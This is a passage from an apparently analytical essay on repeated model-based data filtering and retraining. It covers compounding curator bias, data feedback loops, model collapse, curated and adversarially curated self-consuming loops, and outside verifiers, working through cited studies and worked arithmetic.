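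| Pass | Independent misses: removed | Left | Shared blind spot: removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 89 | 111 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 10 | 101 |

The first pass looks the same in both cases. After that, a developer who watches only the number of removals will be misled, because a pass can remove fewer documents and still leave more harmful ones behind. A third pass that removes 10 documents leaves 101 harmful ones in the corpus, while one that removes 32 leaves 8.

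Successive models seem likely to share some blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text and a developer will probably give them similar filtering instructions. Each new model has also trained on the documents that the last one missed, as if they were ordinary text. It has seen fewer examples of what the filter removed, which may make it worse at recognising that material. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 60% and then 40%, three passes would miss 48 of every 1,000 documents they were meant to remove, even if the models shared no blind spots. A more capable successor might do better, though capability alone didn't make CLIP models better filters.

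*Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) simulates the favourable case, in which each round's error rate is drawn independently of the others. The number of errors falls exponentially. A rule for accepting or rejecting each round's proposed changes makes it fall faster, even when 94% of the proposals would have improved the data. Because the simulation assumes independence, it doesn't test whether real models make independent mistakes.

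*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes a real case in which a second check missed a filter's errors. Developers used Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, to filter pretraining data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. Perspective wrongly flags some language used by minority communities, so the filter removed too much of it, and the grading couldn't reveal the problem because it made the same mistakes. This case involves a filter and a test rather than two generations of filters, but in both situations a second check adds little if it comes from the same source as the first.

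Making independent mistakes on each pass helps Young's method find harmful text, but it also makes the method lose more harmless text, unless someone reviews the removals and puts the harmless documents back. If a filter wrongly removes 2% of harmless documents on each pass, independently of earlier passes, three passes remove 5.9%. For a subject where the false-alarm rate is 30%, only 34% of the harmless documents survive three passes. If the filter flagged the same documents every time, the second and third passes would remove no more harmless documents.

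### When an imbalance compounds

In the audit of DataComp, CLIP filtering multiplied a male-to-female ratio of 1.42 by 1.153. If every pass did the same, the ratio after $n$ passes would be

$$R_n=1.42\times1.153^{\,n}$$

That gives 1.64 after one pass and 1.89 after two. Whether a second pass really has this effect depends on how it works.

| What each later pass does | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
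|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the survivors afresh, with the same relative preference | 1.64 | 1.89 | 2.18 |
| Reuses the old scores with a stricter threshold | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| Reuses the old scores and the old threshold | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Only the first-pass figures come from the audit. The middle row assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and that each pass keeps the same share of the remaining examples. The imbalance still grows, but more slowly, because those examples have already passed the same test. In the last row, every example that passed once passes again, so the imbalance stays the same after the first pass.

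The multiplier stays constant only if each model favours male-labelled images to the same degree, and does so just as strongly among images that earlier filters have already let through. It would grow if training on skewed data made models favour those images more strongly when curating. It would shrink if developers balanced the curator's training data or chose a different kind of curator.

If developers collect a new pool from the web for each generation, bias doesn't compound through the data. The ratio starts again at about 1.42, and filtering raises it above 1.64 only if the new curator is more biased than the old one. This probably matches what large developers do more closely than Young's shrinking corpus does, although a new crawl may also contain text and images that earlier models produced.

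### Four generations of CLIP

In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, the researchers trained a CLIP model on DataComp's smallest pool, used it to select the top 30% of pairs, trained a new model from scratch on those pairs, and repeated the process. Every model chose from the whole pool, so the next model could select a pair that the previous one had rejected.

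| Model | Data chosen by | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | No filter | 13.5 |
| Round 2 | Round 1 model | 14.6 |
| Round 3 | Round 2 model | 15.4 |
| Round 4 | Round 3 model | 15.6 |
| Comparison | OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 |
| One longer run | No filter | 18.4 |

Each model did better than the one before, though the last gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. But the longer run, which used as many training examples as the four rounds combined, easily beat all four models. Repeating the curation therefore wasted computing power if the goal was to raise test scores, though a developer trying to remove dangerous text might still find the extra computing worthwhile.

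The researchers recommend a different version, in which one model keeps training and periodically selects pairs to count double, while the rest of the pool stays in the training data. They warn that training only on the pairs a model selects could lead it towards a biased set of easy examples. Keeping the whole pool means the model can learn from a difficult pair that it misjudged early on and select it later. Young's convergence argument requires that removed documents never return, which rules out correcting mistakes in this way.

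A model trained from scratch on the final mix averaged 19.7, compared with 19.0 for one trained on the whole pool and 17.3 for one trained on only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP preferred. The gap between 19.7 and 19.0 is within the variation between runs. The paper reports test scores but no pass rates by gender, language or country, so the chain could have become more biased while its scores improved.

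### When models label the next dataset

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) measured bias over many generations of models that labelled new examples instead of selecting them. In each round, people labelled $m$ new images, the current model labelled $k$ more, and a new model trained on everything collected so far.

Whether bias grows depends on how a model labels uncertain cases. Suppose two thirds of the pictures in a dataset show nurses, the rest show doctors, and nothing in a picture tells them apart. A model that always chooses the most likely label will mark every new picture "nurse". If the new pictures double the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that assigns "nurse" two thirds of the time and "doctor" one third of the time keeps the share at 67%, but it mislabels more pictures.

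Taori and Hashimoto call a learning algorithm uniformly faithful if its models' bias stays within some margin $\delta$ of the bias in their training data. They prove that the total amplification can then never exceed

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If models label 80% of the new data, the limit is $5\delta$. If they label half, it is $2\delta$.

In an image-classification experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the data was model-labelled, and by 0.3 points when 50% was. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.

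The result was very different for photographs of people doing activities such as cooking. For activities that the dataset associated more with women, human annotators had labelled 70% of the subjects female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, before any feedback. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97% when models had labelled most of the data and 95% when they had labelled half. For activities associated with men, predictions shifted towards "male". Feedback clearly increased the bias, but 20 of the 27 percentage points between 70% and 97% came from the first model, so checking one generation would have revealed most of the increase.

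Applying a threshold to CLIP scores is more like always choosing the most likely label than like sampling one, because the threshold excludes even items that just miss it every time. Giving low-scoring items a small chance of inclusion should therefore make repeated selection more stable. This is an inference from the labelling results, and Taori and Hashimoto didn't test it.

### Model collapse and curated outputs

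Models can also write the next training set. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues reported that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, with rare kinds of content disappearing first. They called this effect model collapse and found it in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model.

Chance alone can remove a rare topic from the training data. If one document in 1,000 is about beekeeping and a model generates 1,000 documents for its successor, the probability that none is about beekeeping is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Then the successor and every model after it have nothing to learn beekeeping from.

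The outcome changes if developers add new data to the old instead of replacing it. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the theory for data that follow a bell curve. With replacement, the spread of the data eventually shrinks to zero. With accumulation, the expected spread, measured as variance, settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

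$$\alpha_n=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples added per round. With 200 samples, the fraction is about 99.2%, so almost nothing is lost.

Curation can undo this protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that keeping only the generated samples closest to a preferred target shrinks the spread to zero, even when data accumulates. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) similarly shows that when users choose their favourite outputs, they come to like the average output more, and the variation in how much they like the outputs vanishes.

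This is a case where the multiplier really does stay constant. When users choose from many outputs at a time, the share of each kind of output $x$ changes according to

$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

where $r(x)$ measures how much users like it. Suppose a model starts by producing two styles equally often, and users would pick style A over style B 60% of the time. The ratio of A to B then grows by 60/40 = 1.5 per round. Style A makes up 88% of the output after five rounds and 98% after ten, although 40% of choices between a pair would have gone to B. Each model generates the next pool in the proportions it has learned, and the same preference then acts on it again. Reusing real data in every round keeps the process more stable.

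Users may also choose dishonestly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Whether the rival's model still improves depends on the sign of roughly

$$(1-\phi)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{r}\big)+\phi\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(e^{r},e^{\tilde r}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the share of malicious users and $\tilde r$ describes their preferences. If these are positively correlated with honest preferences, the model still ends up where honest users would have taken it. If the correlation is negative, that guarantee fails. In the two-style example, attackers who always picked B would need to make only one choice in six to hold the mix at half and half. Wei and Zhang also show that adding real data is not a sufficient defence by itself. They designed attacks that flip a limited number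 of preference labels, and these worked in experiments on synthetic and real data.

### Fresh data and outside checks

Whether models stay stable over repeated retraining depends heavily on the amount of fresh human data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) retrained models of the kind used to generate images on mixtures of real and generated samples. The models drifted as errors built up when 10% of the data in each round was fresh, but stayed stable when 90% was. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on the quality of the first model and how the training set grows, so there is no single safe percentage.

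An outside check can help too, whether it comes from a person or a better model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for a simple linear model that filtering generated data through such a verifier can prevent collapse. But the model $\theta_k$ ends up at the verifier's own belief, $\theta_c$, and not necessarily at the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

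The noise disappears if the amount of verified data keeps growing. But if the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves a model's distance from 11, the model will approach 11 instead of 10.

| Model's estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor first model | 14 | 12.5 | 11.75 | 11.4 | 11 |
| Good first model | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 11 |

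A slightly inaccurate verifier can help a poor model but harm a good one, so a developer who saw it work well on an early model could be wrong to keep using it as the models improve.

Yi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a generator that started from only 500 real images. After 40 rounds with a strong verifier, it scored 21.2 on FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better). A generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.6. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. The strong verifier also tended to reject the kinds of images that were hard for the generator to produce, so the researchers had to select the best 10% of each digit separately to keep easy digits from dominating.

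Qiao and colleagues tested verifiers that see only part of the real world, such as a hospital with records of its own patients. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties, had a model generate four times as many images as it needed, and used various rules to choose which to keep. These are the results for small photographs of animals and vehicles after ten rounds:

| How they chose images | FID (lower is better) | Variety covered (higher is better) |
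|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the centre of the real images | 116 | 0.35 |
| Best match to the real images' statistical pattern | 115 | 0.47 |
| Scores from all ten parties combined | 71 | 0.58 |

Two of the standard rules did worse than choosing at random. When one rule's only real images were of aeroplanes, the other nine categories quickly declined. But the standard rules reduced collapse when each party's images were representative, and on portraits they beat random choice even with skewed references. The problem therefore came from the narrow reference set rather than from selection itself. Combining the parties' views worked best and didn't require them to share their original images.

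In Young's proposal, the verifier is the latest model in the chain. The documents still come from outside the chain, so the model isn't training on its own output, but the standard for judging them may come only from the models. A fixed set of documents labelled by people would provide an outside standard, as long as it covers the models' blind spots.

### Has this happened to real models?

Some small language models have become more biased when repeatedly trained on their own output. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, then on ten rounds of its own continuations. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the original model's articles right-leaning. This rose to 54.5% after training on the balanced human articles, and rose further over the later rounds. As with the cooking photographs, part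 of the shift came before the model trained on its own output. Keeping earlier data in the training set reduced both the growth in bias and the loss of quality.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap between men and women in how accurately a model identifies their occupations from short biographies. When the model was trained repeatedly on human text, the gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points. With synthetic text, it reached between 14 and 20 points, depending on the method. The gap generally grew before scores on the MMLU exam fell significantly, so a developer tracking only those scores would generally have noticed the problem too late.

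Repetition doesn't always have this effect. The title of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) states the opposite result, that repeating finetuning mostly causes no further change. The preference for owls also didn't clearly survive a second round of image selection.

Nobody appears to have shown that a curator's bias grew from one model to the next in a released family of models. The Llama example shows at most that one generation helped filter data for another. The effect would be hard to isolate because developers change the data, the model design and the later training at the same time. The evidence for amplification comes from mathematical models and small experiments, mostly with data that models wrote or labelled. Compounding bias is plausible when models repeatedly select real web data, but it has not been measured.

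A first measurement would be easy because the four-generation CLIP chain used the same small DataComp pool that Hong and colleagues audited, apart from images that have since gone offline. Someone could rebuild the chain, run the audit on each model's selection, and see whether the male-to-female ratio stays near 1.64 or keeps rising.
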